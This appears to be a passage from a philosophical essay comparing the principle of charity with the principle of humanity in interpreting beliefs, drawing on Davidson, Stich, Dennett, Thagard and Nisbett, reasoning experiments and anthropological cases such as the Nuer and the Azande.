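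Jackman also gives more weight to some of a speaker's commitments than to others. One commitment outweighs another if the speaker would keep it after learning that one of them was false. Suppose a man feels drips from an air conditioner and says, "It's raining." An unweighted count of true sentences might lead us to include such drips in what he means by "rain". But if he would withdraw his remark as soon as he saw the air conditioner, the weighted count favours the ordinary meaning. Charity in this form can therefore agree with humanity about many cases of mistaken identity. It gives no verdict on the lemonade seller or the roulette player, since we already know what their words mean and are trying to find out what they think.

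### The flat earth

In one case, Davidson's own verdict seems plainly different from the one the principle of humanity would give. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), where he also recommended tolerance about theoretical matters, he doubted that anyone had ever believed the earth to be flat. His reason was that the ancients lacked too many of the beliefs by which we identify the earth, such as that it is one of several large, cool, solid bodies circling a very large, hot star.

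Someone who follows humanity should have no such doubt. A farmer who sees level ground in every direction has the sort of evidence that would lead most people to think the earth is flat. He has also been in contact with the earth all his life, so he meets Grandy's causal condition for having beliefs about it. Attributing the belief to him also helps us predict what he will do. If he refuses to join a voyage because he is afraid of reaching the edge, an interpreter who denies that he has any belief about the earth's shape will struggle to explain why.

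Gibson also argues against Davidson that even if we are unsure what the ancients believed, it doesn't follow that there was no definite fact about it. Mathematicians can be unsure whether a conjecture is true without its truth being indefinite. Gibson adds that on a causal theory of reference, such as Saul Kripke's theory of names, people can refer to a thing even if most of what they believe about it is false.

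But charity probably did not require Davidson to say this. The farmer knows that the earth is under his feet, that crops grow in it, and that it has hills and rivers. An interpreter who counted these beliefs could find plenty of truth in his view of the earth and still attribute to him the mistake about its shape. Davidson gave more weight to astronomy, which the farmer had no opportunity to learn. The case is therefore good evidence that Davidson himself did not always judge errors by how natural they were for the people who made them. It is weaker evidence against Fitzgerald, whose claim is about what Davidson's refined principle allows.

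### Maximising rationality or knowledge

Robert Williams, whose theory Siantonas examines, holds that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes best rational sense of how she is disposed to act, given what she has experienced. Suppose Lucy visits a house in York, goes home to Leeds and signs the papers to buy it. We would say she believes that the house is still there. But she would act the same way if she believed that nothing exists beyond what she can currently see and hear, and that the house will exist again when she goes to sleep there on Tuesday. That belief is consistent with everything else she thinks, so Williams rules it out by appealing to *substantive* rationality, the idea that some beliefs and desires are unreasonable in themselves. A follower of humanity also rejects this interpretation, but on the grounds that people don't think that way. The two approaches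 can disagree when an attitude is common but unreasonable. Stich describes a man called Smith who is allergic to chocolate, knows that one taste will give him a week of painful hives, and still buys a chocolate bar and gobbles it down. If the evidence left room for doubt about what Smith knew, Williams's theory would favour an interpretation that gave him a sensible reason, such as believing he had outgrown the allergy. Under humanity, the interpreter can say that he had a craving and gave in to it, as people often do. How much the verdicts differ depends on what counts as substantively rational, which Williams leaves largely to epistemology.

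Timothy Williamson proposes in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004) that interpretation should maximise knowledge rather than truth. Al-Khalfa (2025), in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*, quotes a later example of Williamson's in which Emanuel looks at a stranger, Celia, and invents a detailed life story for her. None of it is true of Celia, but by coincidence it all fits Elsie, whom Emanuel has never seen or heard of. If we maximise true beliefs, he is thinking of Elsie. If we maximise knowledge, he is thinking of Celia, because he can see her and cannot know anything about Elsie. Humanity also supports Celia, and it agrees with knowledge maximisation about the flat earth, since nobody could know that the earth was round before making the relevant observations. Siantonas explains that people can still be wrong under knowledge maximisation because the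 same concepts recur in many of their beliefs, and sometimes no consistent interpretation of those concepts turns every belief into knowledge. But the theory can also disagree with humanity. In a case Al-Khalfa adapts from Kripke, a man meets a butcher called Jones, and the next day sees Smith raking leaves and takes him for Jones. He watches Smith all day and learns a great deal about him. In Al-Khalfa's simplified model, seven of the man's sentences express knowledge if "Jones" means Jones, and twelve do if it means Smith, so a simple count makes the name refer to the wrong man. Counting known facts instead of sentences restores the ordinary answer, by seven to five, but Al-Khalfa gives another version in which that count is tied. Under humanity, it makes no difference how much the man has learned about Smith. He has mistaken one man for another at a distance, as any of us might, and his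 beliefs about what "Jones" is doing in the garden are false beliefs about the butcher.

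## Does it avoid making human rationality true by definition?

By the early 1980s, psychologists were reporting that people reason badly in many ways, and several philosophers replied that the psychologists must have run flawed experiments or misinterpreted the results. Stich (1985) took the psychologists' side in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*

He reconstructed an argument that he thought Dennett had at least flirted with. It starts from Dennett's idea of an intentional system, which is anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict by treating it as rational. Such a system believes what it ought to believe, given its senses, needs and history. It wants what it ought to want, and it does whatever would be rational with those beliefs and desires. Dennett held that our ordinary talk of belief and desire gets its meaning from these assumptions. The argument then runs as follows:

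1. When we attribute beliefs to someone, we presuppose that he is fully rational.
2. So if someone isn't rational, we can't coherently attribute beliefs to him.
3. To infer is to form new beliefs from old ones or from perception.
4. So someone who seems to infer irrationally has no beliefs, and is not inferring at all.
5. So nobody infers irrationally, and no experiment could show that people systematically do.

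As Stich points out, this doesn't prove that people are rational. They might have no beliefs, and then we would have to explain their behaviour in some other way. But anyone who accepts the argument and thinks that people do have beliefs must reject a large body of experimental work.

### What the experiments found

In the selection task, the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four cards, each with a mask over one half.

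| Card | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circle | Masked |
| B | No circle | Masked |
| C | Masked | Circle |
| D | Masked | No circle |

Participants had to say which masks they would need to remove to find out whether every one of these cards with a circle on the left also has one on the right. Only a card with a circle on the left and none on the right would break the rule, so the correct answer is A and D. In one group of 128 university students, five got it right. The most common wrong answers were A and C, and A alone.

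Some of those who chose only A then took the masks off both A and D and found a circle under each. Many of them agreed that D broke the rule but still insisted that they had needed to see only A.

A defender of charity might suggest that the students took "if" to mean "if and only if". But any of the four cards could break a rule of that kind, so they would have needed to see all four, and both common answers would still be wrong. The students probably didn't have trouble with conditional rules in general, either. When Johnson-Laird and two colleagues asked which envelopes to turn over to check the rule "If it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it", 22 out of 24 people answered correctly. (Stich also refers to a paper by Griggs and Cox whose title calls this effect of realistic material "elusive".)

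Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people personality profiles and asked how likely it was that the person described belonged to some group. If a profile made a man seem unlikely to be a lawyer but likely to be a Republican, people thought it moderately likely that he was a Republican lawyer. That can't be right, because every Republican lawyer is a lawyer. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people compare the profile with each stereotype and average the results. Suppose the profile suggests a 10% chance that the man is a lawyer and an 80% chance that he is a Republican. The chance that he is both can't be more than 10%, but someone who averages will say 45%.

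In this experiment, one group judged the simple categories and another judged the compound ones, so no participant had to contradict himself. An interpreter who considered participants one at a time could credit each with consistent beliefs. The evidence of error comes from comparing the groups, since people who reasoned well would have given lower estimates, on the whole, for Republican lawyers than for lawyers.

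Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and their colleagues found that beliefs can outlast the evidence for them. They asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false reports of how well they were doing. Afterwards, the experimenters explained the deception and showed each participant the instruction sheet that had assigned them to the success, failure or average group. Those told they were doing well still rated their ability much higher than the average group did, and those told they were doing badly rated theirs lower.

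### Familiar and incomprehensible errors

Stich rejects the argument at its first step, because we often describe people in terms of beliefs without presupposing that they are fully rational. Suppose an astronaut sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a dangerous spin. The on-board computer may have been down, and he made a slip when he worked out the setting by hand. Or he may have seen an asteroid through the window and known that its gravity was acting on the craft, but forgotten to take it into account.

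Both explanations describe a man who had beliefs and failed to draw the right conclusion from them. On Dennett's theory, these explanations should be incoherent, yet we understand them at once. We also need explanations like these to excuse people, blame them or call them absent-minded.

We accept only some errors as excuses. We excuse Oscar, the engineer who missed an equation that depended on an unproved theorem, but not Otto, who says he saw the red light but never thought of ordering an evacuation. To believe Otto, we would have to think him irrational in a way we can't imagine being ourselves.

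Dennett had cited Quine in support, on the grounds that an inconsistency is the best evidence that we have misdescribed someone's beliefs. Stich replies that Quine was talking about *obvious* inconsistency. Quine's translator imagines herself in the speaker's position, and she knows that she isn't perfectly rational. She should therefore be suspicious if the speaker seems to accept "*p* and not *p*", but not if he has overlooked a distant consequence of what he believes.

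In place of Dennett's presupposition, Stich proposes that when we attribute beliefs to people, we presuppose that they are like us in the relevant ways. We can comfortably describe errors we can imagine making, such as those in the experiments, and have reason to doubt our description only when we can't imagine making the error. This proposal is very close to Grandy's principle, although Stich developed it from Quine's remarks about projection.

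Stich's proposal explains why blatant contradictions make us doubt our interpretation, which is the fact Dennett relied on. Unlike Dennett's theory, it also explains why we have no trouble saying what the students in the selection task believed. They thought they needed to see cards A and C, and they defended this view vigorously.

Dennett could reply that he was trying to replace the everyday notions of belief and desire with clearer ones that kept everything worth caring about, not to describe our ordinary practice exactly. Stich answers that we would lose too much. We could no longer say how people fall short in their thinking or how they learn to do better, and the psychology of reasoning would consist of incoherent hypotheses. We would also lose many ordinary descriptions of what people want. For example, Brown collects spiders, though he doesn't find them pretty, and spends his holiday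 in the Nevada desert looking for one more, though he dislikes the heat. It isn't true that he *ought* to want that spider, so on Dennett's account we couldn't say that he wants it.

### Dennett's hard line and soft line

According to Stich, Dennett's work contains two ways of dealing with irrationality. On the hard line, we keep the ideal of full rationality, and when a person departs from it, we can no longer describe him in terms of beliefs. We then have to explain his behaviour by how he is built, as we might explain a faulty machine.

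Dennett knew that people predict one another's lapses. A chess player might predict that her opponent will forget about the knight as soon as she moves her queen. Dennett regarded this as a loose generalisation about human frailty. He thought that if psychologists ever supported it rigorously, they would restate it as a claim about design or physical make-up, without mentioning beliefs.

Stich thinks the hard line depends on an ambiguity. We can't coherently describe a *perfectly rational* system as holding irrational beliefs, but this tautology doesn't imply that we can't coherently describe a man who has miscalculated his bank balance.

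Dennett also suggested that evolution would keep real creatures close to the ideal. If true beliefs help animals to survive, natural selection should favour ways of thinking that mostly produce true beliefs, and these should be rational. Stich uses experiments on rats to challenge the claim about truth. John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After one episode the rats avoided the flavour. Other laboratories got the same result when up to twelve hours separated the meal from the radiation. Stich suspects that most of the illnesses wild rats suffer don't come from distinctively flavoured food. If so, rats that avoid a flavour after an illness are usually wrong about the cause, but natural selection could still favour the habit, because avoiding harmless food hurts a rat far less than eating poison does.

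A way of thinking that usually gives true beliefs need not be rational everywhere, either. One species of toad learns in a single trial to avoid a nasty-tasting millipede, yet it will keep swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it is too full to jump. Its rule for what to eat works well where the toad evolved but badly in the laboratory. Stich thinks many human errors arise the same way, when people apply a rule of thumb to problems their ancestors never met.

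Dennett could protect the hard line by defining rational thinking as whatever natural selection favours. But the psychologists claimed that people break the rules of logic and probability, not that their habits of thought didn't evolve, so the definition would not refute their findings.

The soft line allows for imperfect believers. Dennett considered giving each person *S* a set *T* of transformations, which lead from beliefs to further beliefs. If we know that *S* believes *p*, we apply the transformations in *T* to find out what else *S* believes. An ideally rational person's set would contain every valid transformation, while a real person's would contain fewer, though it couldn't be empty.

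This can represent some results of the selection task. Suppose a student's set includes the step from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*" to "*q*", but not the one from "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*" to "not *p*". She will see why card A matters but may overlook card D. Choosing card C as well suggests a different fault, perhaps an invalid step from "if *p* then *q*" and "*q*" to "*p*". Dennett said only that a real person's set has less in it than the ideal one. To represent this fault, or the habit of averaging probabilities, we have to add steps that the ideal set doesn't contain.

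Dennett doubted that anyone could justify choosing a particular set. He compared a theory of belief that permits a fixed amount of error to a chess rulebook with an extra "Official Tolerance Rule", under which a game with no more than *k* illegal moves counts as legal. But an interpreter who follows the principle of humanity describes how people think rather than laying down rules for good thinking, and so can attribute a fallacy without approving of it. In the same way, someone can report that beginners at chess often move their knights wrongly without making those moves legal.

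Dennett later became more sympathetic to the soft line. He granted that we correct our attributions using what we have learned about human beings, but insisted that all of this knowledge is added to an underlying normative framework. Stich sees no need for the framework and doubts that we know what it would contain. He asks, for example, whether Descartes ought to have believed his theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food.

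Dennett (1981) kept both defences in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, his reply to Stich. A person who reasons badly may still be close enough to a rational agent for us to predict most of what he does. Or he may be rational by a more modest standard, such as one that lets him stop looking once he finds an option that is good enough.

Neither defence removes the difficulty. People's closeness to the ideal explains why treating them as rational works so often, but it doesn't help us predict which mistake the students will make with the cards. A more modest standard is reasonable for creatures with little time and limited memories, but if we lower it every time an experiment shows people falling short, we make them rational by definition again. And even if a lower standard excuses a student for overlooking card D, it doesn't explain why, after seeing that D breaks the rule, she insists that she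 never needed to look at it.

### How much evidence should an interpreter demand?

Stich's reply permits interpreters to attribute errors, but leaves open how readily they should do so. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five strengths of charity, from the weakest to the strictest:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not give the interpretation that they are irrational any special favour in advance.
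3. Do not judge them irrational unless you have an empirically justified account of what they are doing instead of following the normative standard.
4. Judge them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never judge them irrational.

A normative standard is a rule of logic, probability or decision theory for judging whether reasoning or choice is correct. Thagard and Nisbett apply the five strengths separately to translation, inference and choice, which gives fifteen principles. They think the two weakest give too little guidance, because we shouldn't judge people irrational lightly. They reject the two strictest because how often people depart from normative standards is an empirical question, and an interpreter who has nearly ruled out such departures in advance may fail to discover them.

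One of their examples concerns sample size. People say that a hospital with 15 births a day is no more likely than one with 45 to have a day with an unusual proportion of boys. But if each baby is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, the chance that more than 60% are boys is about 15% with 15 births and about 7% with 45. An interpreter at the fifth level would have to find some misunderstanding or hidden purpose to explain this answer. At the third level, she can say that people lack a statistical rule, or fail to apply it, and are relying on simpler ways of thinking.

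Some defenders of rationality suppose that people have a sound mechanism for reasoning and that other factors interfere with it. Thagard and Nisbett reply that if people regularly make the same kind of mistake, we will have to invent so many interferences that it is simpler to suppose the mechanism itself is unsound.

The third level also allows a translator to attribute a contradiction. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. He used the German words for "and" and "not" in familiar ways, and he meant to challenge the principle that nothing can be both true and false, because he thought Zeno's paradoxes had shown motion to be contradictory. This explains why he accepted a contradiction, so we have no reason to look for a consistent translation. Thagard and Nisbett chose an example from European philosophy partly because critics can always object that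 an anthropologist has not understood a foreign people well enough.

Thagard and Nisbett are more cautious about choice, since there may always be some belief or desire that would make sense of an odd decision. When people bet badly in experiments, critics sometimes say the bettors were trying to enjoy themselves or protect their self-esteem, not to win money. Thagard and Nisbett allow that this may be true, but they want independent evidence for it.

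Their third level fits well with Grandy's view that interpretation should help us predict people. We can't predict what someone will say next if we say only that he is irrational about probability. But if we say that he averages, we can predict that he will think a man is more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer, and most likely of all to be a Republican.

The principle of humanity differs from the third level because it puts the same demand on every interpretation. Thagard and Nisbett require a special account only when the interpreter finds someone irrational. Under humanity, a rational belief can need as much explaining as a fallacy. For example, an interpreter who thinks that a roulette player has secret knowledge of the wheel must explain how the player could have acquired it.

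### Where do the probabilities come from?

Quine said that silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation. Thagard and Nisbett think this wording suggests their third level, although Quine's tests for "and" and "not" suggest the fifth. If he meant the remark as a claim about probability, he needed a way to know how probable various mistakes are.

Stich criticised Quine's attempt to base charity on such probabilities, and in 1990 the philosopher David Henderson defended it. If Quine was right, charity rests on a finding about human beings that further evidence might overturn. Without evidence for those probabilities, charity starts to look like something interpreters assume.

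The circularity that Davidson faced arises here too, because we learn how often people are silly by interpreting them. Suppose a linguist has translated a hundred languages and revised each translation whenever it made the speakers contradict themselves. Her records contain no contradictions, but she can't cite this as evidence that contradictions are rare, because she removed them herself.

Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, had already limited charity in a way that helps with this. He argued that it applies only in the early stages of making a translation manual. At that point it is a special case of his principle of explicability, which is to translate so that speakers have beliefs and practices we can explain. Once we can explain how the speakers think, charity no longer constrains us, and we can attribute mistakes to them. Toadvine, in *Hermeneutics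 and the Principle of Explicability*, describes Henderson's later book as absorbing charity into this wider principle while explaining its limits.

Henderson's account allows the linguist to start by assuming that people are mostly sensible and end by concluding that they are not. This avoids circularity only if her later evidence doesn't depend entirely on her first assumption. In the selection task it doesn't, because we know what the students mean by "circle" and "left" from many conversations that have nothing to do with testing rules, and we could keep those translations whatever the students said about card D.

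### Which discoveries does humanity allow?

The principle of humanity allows an interpreter to attribute the errors that psychologists reported, but it is less clear how she could discover such an error herself. Before Wason ran his experiments, nobody had much reason to expect students to overlook card D. An interpreter who attributes only the errors she expects might have concluded that the students had misread the instructions. On the empirical reading, however, she can revise her expectations in light of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of misreading over bad reasoning. She rewords the instructions five times, and the students keep making the mistake. If the five results are independent, and each is five times as likely under bad reasoning as under misreading, the odds shift by a factor of 5⁵, or 3,125. Bad reasoning is then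 about three times as probable as misreading. Under strict charity, the probability of bad reasoning starts at zero and stays there whatever the students do.

But to judge people irrational, we need a normative standard as well as a pattern of thought to attribute to them. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that our standards come from people's own intuitions about how to reason. As Stich explains his argument, a logician builds a theory of good reasoning by finding the simplest principles that fit most of those intuitions. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason, or competence, uses the same intuitions in the same way, so the two theories must agree. On this view, people can still make mistakes through inattention or poor memory, as speakers sometimes utter ungrammatical sentences, but their competence can't be at fault.

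Someone could accept both Cohen's argument and the principle of humanity. She would attribute the gambler's fallacy to a roulette player but call it only a slip. So the principle avoids making human rationality true by definition only if we also have a standard of rationality that people's untrained intuitions don't settle.

There are good reasons to think we have a standard of good reasoning that doesn't depend on untrained intuition. Stich observes that people may differ in how they reason as much as they differ in dialect, and Cohen doesn't say whose competence sets the standard. Stich and Nisbett proposed judging reasoning by the principles that experts in the subject accept after reflection. Thagard and Nisbett add that methods of inference have improved greatly over the past 400 years, while nobody would say that English grammar has. University students also reason better about everyday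 problems after training in statistics. If untrained intuition settled what counts as good reasoning, it would be hard to explain what the students had learned.

Davidson's followers could reply, as he argued, that people can be wrong about a thing only if they are right about much of it. For example, a student can be wrong about card D only if she knows that there are four cards and that the masks hide something.

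This seems right, but it doesn't undermine the experiments. A person has a vast number of ordinary beliefs about cards, cups and doors, and most of them could be true even if she misjudged every probability she was asked about. The claim that people can't be wrong about everything is much weaker than the claim that they can't be systematically irrational about anything.

Davidson also tried to show that most of our beliefs must be true by imagining an interpreter who knows everything. To understand us, this interpreter would have to share most of our beliefs, and since all of the interpreter's beliefs are true, most of ours would be too. Stich objects that this assumes what Davidson wanted to prove, because if most of our beliefs were false, the interpreter would be unable to understand us. According to Thagard and Nisbett, the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that we can start interpreting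 people without assuming that most of their beliefs are true, because we can see which objects they are interacting with.

What humanity still excludes depends on how we read it. On a strict self-projection reading, a logician who picks A and D could never discover that students get the problem wrong. Stich's version requires only that we can *imagine* making the error, and the logician can probably imagine overlooking card D. She may find it much harder to imagine seeing that card D breaks the rule and then insisting that she hadn't needed to check it, a reaction Stich himself calls startling. If she relies on her imagination, she will suspect that these people have misunderstood the question, but on the empirical reading she can accept that many people do think this way, because the experimenters found it repeatedly.

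On the empirical reading, we could eventually attribute to someone any error that follows a pattern. The reading excludes only thinking so disordered that no evidence could favour one account of a person's beliefs over another. Suppose a man comes to believe, every Tuesday, the opposite of whatever he reads in the newspaper. On the first Tuesday, we would look for almost any other explanation. After a year, we might predict from the newspaper's weather forecast whether he would carry an umbrella, even though none of us could imagine thinking as he does. Grandy's refusal to accept patterns "too bizarre for us to make sense of" would exclude this interpretation, but his emphasis on prediction would support it.

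## Does it make likeness to the interpreter true by definition instead?

An interpreter who attributes only the errors she can imagine making will never find anyone whose mistakes are foreign to her. The principle of charity threatened to make "believers are rational" true whatever the evidence. If the principle of humanity tells interpreters to project themselves onto others, it seems to do the same for "believers are like us".

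Stich accepts much of this as an account of how we ordinarily talk about belief. He says that "we measure others not against an idealized standard but against ourselves", and calls this "Protagorean parochialism", after the Greek philosopher Protagoras, who held that man is the measure of all things. He grants that, as a result, we cannot explain "the exotic and the insane" in terms of belief and desire.

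On his theory, when Smith says that John believes it is raining, Smith means that John is in a state similar to the one that would lead Smith himself to say "It's raining" and mean it. The similarity depends partly on what the person infers from being in that state. If John's state led him to hang out his washing and expect dry streets, Smith would hesitate to call it a belief that it is raining.

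The similarity can be loose. In a story by Dennett, Jacques shoots a Frenchman called Pierre in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder there, though they learned of it and will respond to it in very different ways. Stich says that their states need only be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation.

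This helps with some cases that parochialism seems to exclude. We readily say that a man with paranoid delusions believes his neighbours can hear his thoughts, though few of us can imagine coming to believe that. Once he believes it, he acts much as we would, avoiding the neighbours and perhaps moving house. That may be all the likeness we need, even though his belief has a strange origin.

Stich also thinks that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour. A person too unlike us to have "beliefs" in the ordinary sense would still have such states, and psychologists could study them under another name. Fodor and Lepore make a related point against Dennett. If most beliefs must be true by definition, then people who are mostly wrong have no beliefs, but they may have "shmeliefs", which work exactly as beliefs do except that no definition requires most of them to be true. If we defined beliefs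 as states like our own, people too unlike us to have beliefs could likewise have shmeliefs. The definition would guarantee that all believers are like us, but we would still have to find out how many people are believers and what inner states the rest have.

### When interpreters differ

Suppose a man sits through a dull film to the end. Ann does the same when she has paid for a ticket, because leaving feels like a waste of money. Ben has never felt this. He walks out of dull films, because the money is gone whether he stays or not.

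If each of them relies on self-projection, Ann will say the man is bored but doesn't want to waste his ticket. Ben will say he must be enjoying the film, or must expect it to get better. As with the game-show contestant, a further offer would test the two explanations. Given a free ticket to an equally dull film, the man should leave early if Ann is right and stay if Ben is.

As a theory of what belief is, self-projection has the odder result that two people who seem to contradict each other may both be right. Suppose Ann is right when she says, "He thinks leaving would waste his money," and Ben replies, "No, he doesn't. Nobody could think that." If each is only comparing the man's state with their own states, Ben may be right too, just as two people facing each other may both be right when one says the door is on the left and the other says it isn't. Stich could say that the purposes of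 their conversation settle how similar the states must be, but Ann and Ben would still have to agree on whose habits to compare the man with.

### The child and the philosopher

Fodor and Lepore raise two objections to projection, which they treat as a theory of what sentences about belief mean.

In the first, a three-year-old hears his father, Smith, talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction (roughly, the difference between sentences that are true because of what their words mean and those that are true because of how the world is). The child thinks his father must have beliefs about this distinction that he himself can't understand or put into words. He is probably right, but on the projective theory his thought contradicts itself. It means both that his father is in a state that would normally lead the child to say certain things about the distinction and that there are no such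 things for the child to say.

Fodor and Lepore give a second version using Twin Earth, Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet where the liquid called "water" looks like ours but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. You have a twin there who says "Water is wet." On the usual view of the example, you can't have the belief he expresses, because you have never had any contact with XYZ. So if the projective theory is right, you can't coherently say that he is expressing any belief. Fodor and Lepore compare someone who accepts this to a megalomaniac who thinks mountains exist only if he can say that they do.

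This objection is serious for the projective theory but does little damage to Grandy's principle as a method. Grandy was telling translators how to choose between interpretations, not claiming that people have only the beliefs their translators can express. The child can't interpret his father's remarks, but he has plenty of evidence that adults know things he doesn't, so on the empirical reading he should expect his father to have such beliefs. Grandy's causal condition also handles the case of the twin, whose word "water" should refer to the liquid he has drunk and washed in, so we can work out what his belief is about even though we can't share it.

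The second objection is aimed at Dennett, who took projection as one reason to think that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs. Fodor and Lepore reply that a fact can involve an interpreter and still be a fact. We usually think of believing as a relation between a creature, its mental state and a proposition, and the projective theory adds the interpreter as a fourth term. But John either is or isn't in the sort of state that would normally make Smith say "It's raining", and if he is, Smith's report that John believes it's raining is true.

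Dennett might answer that nothing settles whether John's state is of the same sort as Smith's. Fodor and Lepore point out that he would then be assuming that whether states are of the same sort depends on interpretation, which is what projection was supposed to show. Stich can accept their point, since he never denied that people have inner states of the kind we call beliefs. Fodor and Lepore describe Stich's conclusions from projection as methodological. Relativity to an interpreter might make talk of belief unsuitable for science, but that is not the same as saying that there are no beliefs.

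### Translating a contradiction

The principle of humanity could still mislead a translator in practice. Lukes (1967), in *Some problems about rationality*, quotes the anthropologist Ernest Gellner's complaint that colleagues who find good sense in everything people say have ensured "in advance of any inquiry" that no society will seem to hold absurd beliefs. Similarly, a translator who always chooses the most familiar interpretation may think she has discovered that people everywhere are like her.

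Reports that a people accept contradictions are a good test of this. Thagard and Nisbett take one from the philosopher John Kekes. The Nuer, who live mainly in South Sudan, say that swamp light is spirit but deny that spirit is swamp light. If "is" means "is the same thing as", this breaks a law of logic, just as it would to say that the morning star is Venus but deny that Venus is the morning star. Kekes thinks it does mean this, but that we can still understand the Nuer because we know enough about their language and customs to explain and predict what they say.

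But "is" has other uses. When we hear a knock and say "That's the postman", we mean that the knock is a sign of him. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, the anthropologist whose work Kekes was discussing, understood Nuer religion in much this way. Bishop (2020), in *The Animistic Religion and Culture of the Nuer*, quotes him as saying that the Nuer regard almost any natural event that matters to people as a manifestation of Spirit, and know God chiefly by such signs. Evans-Pritchard gave a similar account of the Nuer statement that twins are birds. As Lukes reports it, the Nuer associate both with Spirit, and the statement involves no contradiction for someone who thinks in Nuer.

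The translator can test this reading rather than accept it just because it sounds natural to her. Suppose the Nuer also say that rain is spirit. If they mean that rain and swamp light are each the same thing as spirit, they ought to agree that rain is swamp light, but they need not agree if they mean that both are signs of spirit. Evans-Pritchard's account of Nuer religion makes the second reading more plausible, so the remark about swamp light is weak evidence that anyone accepts a contradiction.

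Thagard and Nisbett's second example comes from Gellner's work on the Berbers of central Morocco. An *agurram* is a man with a special religious status. The Berbers believe that God selects such men, but the surrounding tribesmen select them by using their services. Gellner thought the concept incoherent, because an *agurram* must have a reputation for certain qualities without really possessing them. He argued that an interpreter who explained the incoherence away would miss its part in social life.

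As described, though, no one believes a contradiction here. The tribesmen believe that God chose the man, and they are wrong about how he got his position. People often make this kind of mistake. For example, diners see a full restaurant and assume the food drew the crowd, when most people came in because the place looked full. Under the principle of humanity, the translator can attribute the belief about God to the tribesmen and give the social explanation as her own.

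Gellner seems to have conflated the two. In *The Concept of Cultural Translation in British Social Anthropology*, Asad (1986) objects that Gellner took the true meaning of what the Berbers say to be that the voice of God is really the voice of the people, which they would accept only in an ideal situation. Asad remarks that a Berber who could say this would have become "something coming to resemble Professor Gellner". The objection is telling because Gellner had set out to stop anthropologists from making other people out to be too much like themselves.

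Evans-Pritchard's work on the Azande of central Africa, which Lukes also discusses, is a better case. The Azande thought they could prove that a man had been a witch by finding witchcraft-substance in his intestines after his death. They also thought the substance passed down the male line. A clan is a group of people related through that line, so one proven witch should make the whole clan witches. According to Evans-Pritchard, the Azande could follow this argument but did not accept the conclusion. He explained that they had no theoretical interest in the matter and that nothing in their dealings with witchcraft forced them to consider it. The philosopher Peter Winch replied that the European was at fault for pressing Zande ideas further than they naturally go.

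An outsider could have expected this from what people do at home. Someone who thinks that breaking a mirror brings seven years' bad luck has probably never worked out what that implies for people who break mirrors at work, such as glaziers. People also often reject a conclusion without being able to find a flaw in the argument for it. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that a flying arrow is in just one place at any instant, so it isn't moving at that instant, and since its whole flight consists of instants, it never moves. Most people who hear this argument can't say what is wrong with it but still believe that arrows move.

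In the passage about motion that Thagard and Nisbett cite, Hegel took the rarer view that motion is both real and contradictory. Few people would expect a philosopher to hold this view before opening his book, but readers who follow him through Zeno's arguments can see how he reached it, even if they can't imagine agreeing with him.

Quine thought a contradiction would spread through a person's beliefs, because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. Thagard and Nisbett answer that logic permits inferences without requiring us to make them, and that people probably keep their beliefs in partly separate systems. Hegel could believe that motion is contradictory and still work out when to leave for a lecture. Grandy's principle therefore allows a translator to attribute that belief to him, since most of the pattern is familiar.

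### Learning how a community thinks

An outsider who has never heard of Nuer religion has no reason to expect anyone to say that twins are birds, but after a year in a Nuer village, she expects it. If a person's situation includes how the people around him think, the principle of humanity allows her to attribute their habits of thought to him, however strange she found them at first.

This threatens to make the principle empty. Suppose a translator thinks some villagers have told her that stones are asleep. She could write in her notes "People here think stones sleep", and cite the note as evidence that her translation attributes to them just the belief we should expect. She could defend any translation this way.

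To avoid this, she has to test the supposed habit on remarks and actions that she didn't use to identify it, because a habit that fits only the sentence that puzzled her doesn't explain it. If the villagers think stones sleep, they should have something to say about when stones wake up. If their word just means "motionless", they should also apply it to a beached canoe.

Henderson's principle of explicability requires much the same. As Toadvine presents it, an interpreter should expect the beliefs and errors that our best generalisations about people predict. She tests her translation and her psychological theory together, so when they fail to predict what people say, either may be wrong. Toadvine gives the example of Southern Baptists who admit that omnipotence involves a paradox (could God make a stone too heavy for God to lift?) and still insist that God is omnipotent. An interpreter who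 has met this often can expect it from the next Baptist, but to explain it she also needs an account of why religious convictions are so tenacious.

Read this way, the principle of humanity still has content, but it loses much of what made it distinctive. Grandy asked for a pattern as similar to ours as possible, whereas a translator who follows Henderson assumes similarity only until she has evidence against it.

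Winch holds that standards of rationality vary from one society to another. Lukes replies that some standards must be common to any people whose language we can learn. Such people must distinguish truth from falsehood, or we could never agree with them about which object we were both pointing at. They must also treat the truth of a statement as ruling out its denial, or they couldn't reason from one truth to another. Lukes allows that particular beliefs may break these rules. He also allows that we can discover other standards, such as what counts as a good reason for a religious belief, only by studying the society. If he is right, interpreter and subject must be alike in some ways, but much less alike than Stich's parochialism requires, because two peoples could share these standards and hardly ever make the same mistakes.

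### Earlier interpretations

The best reply to the charge of parochialism is that an interpreter doesn't have to measure people against herself. On the empirical reading, Ben should consult the evidence about how people behave when they have paid for something, and a translator of Nuer should consult what others have learned about the Nuer. But that evidence consists largely of earlier interpretations, made by people who had to begin with some assumptions about the people they were interpreting.

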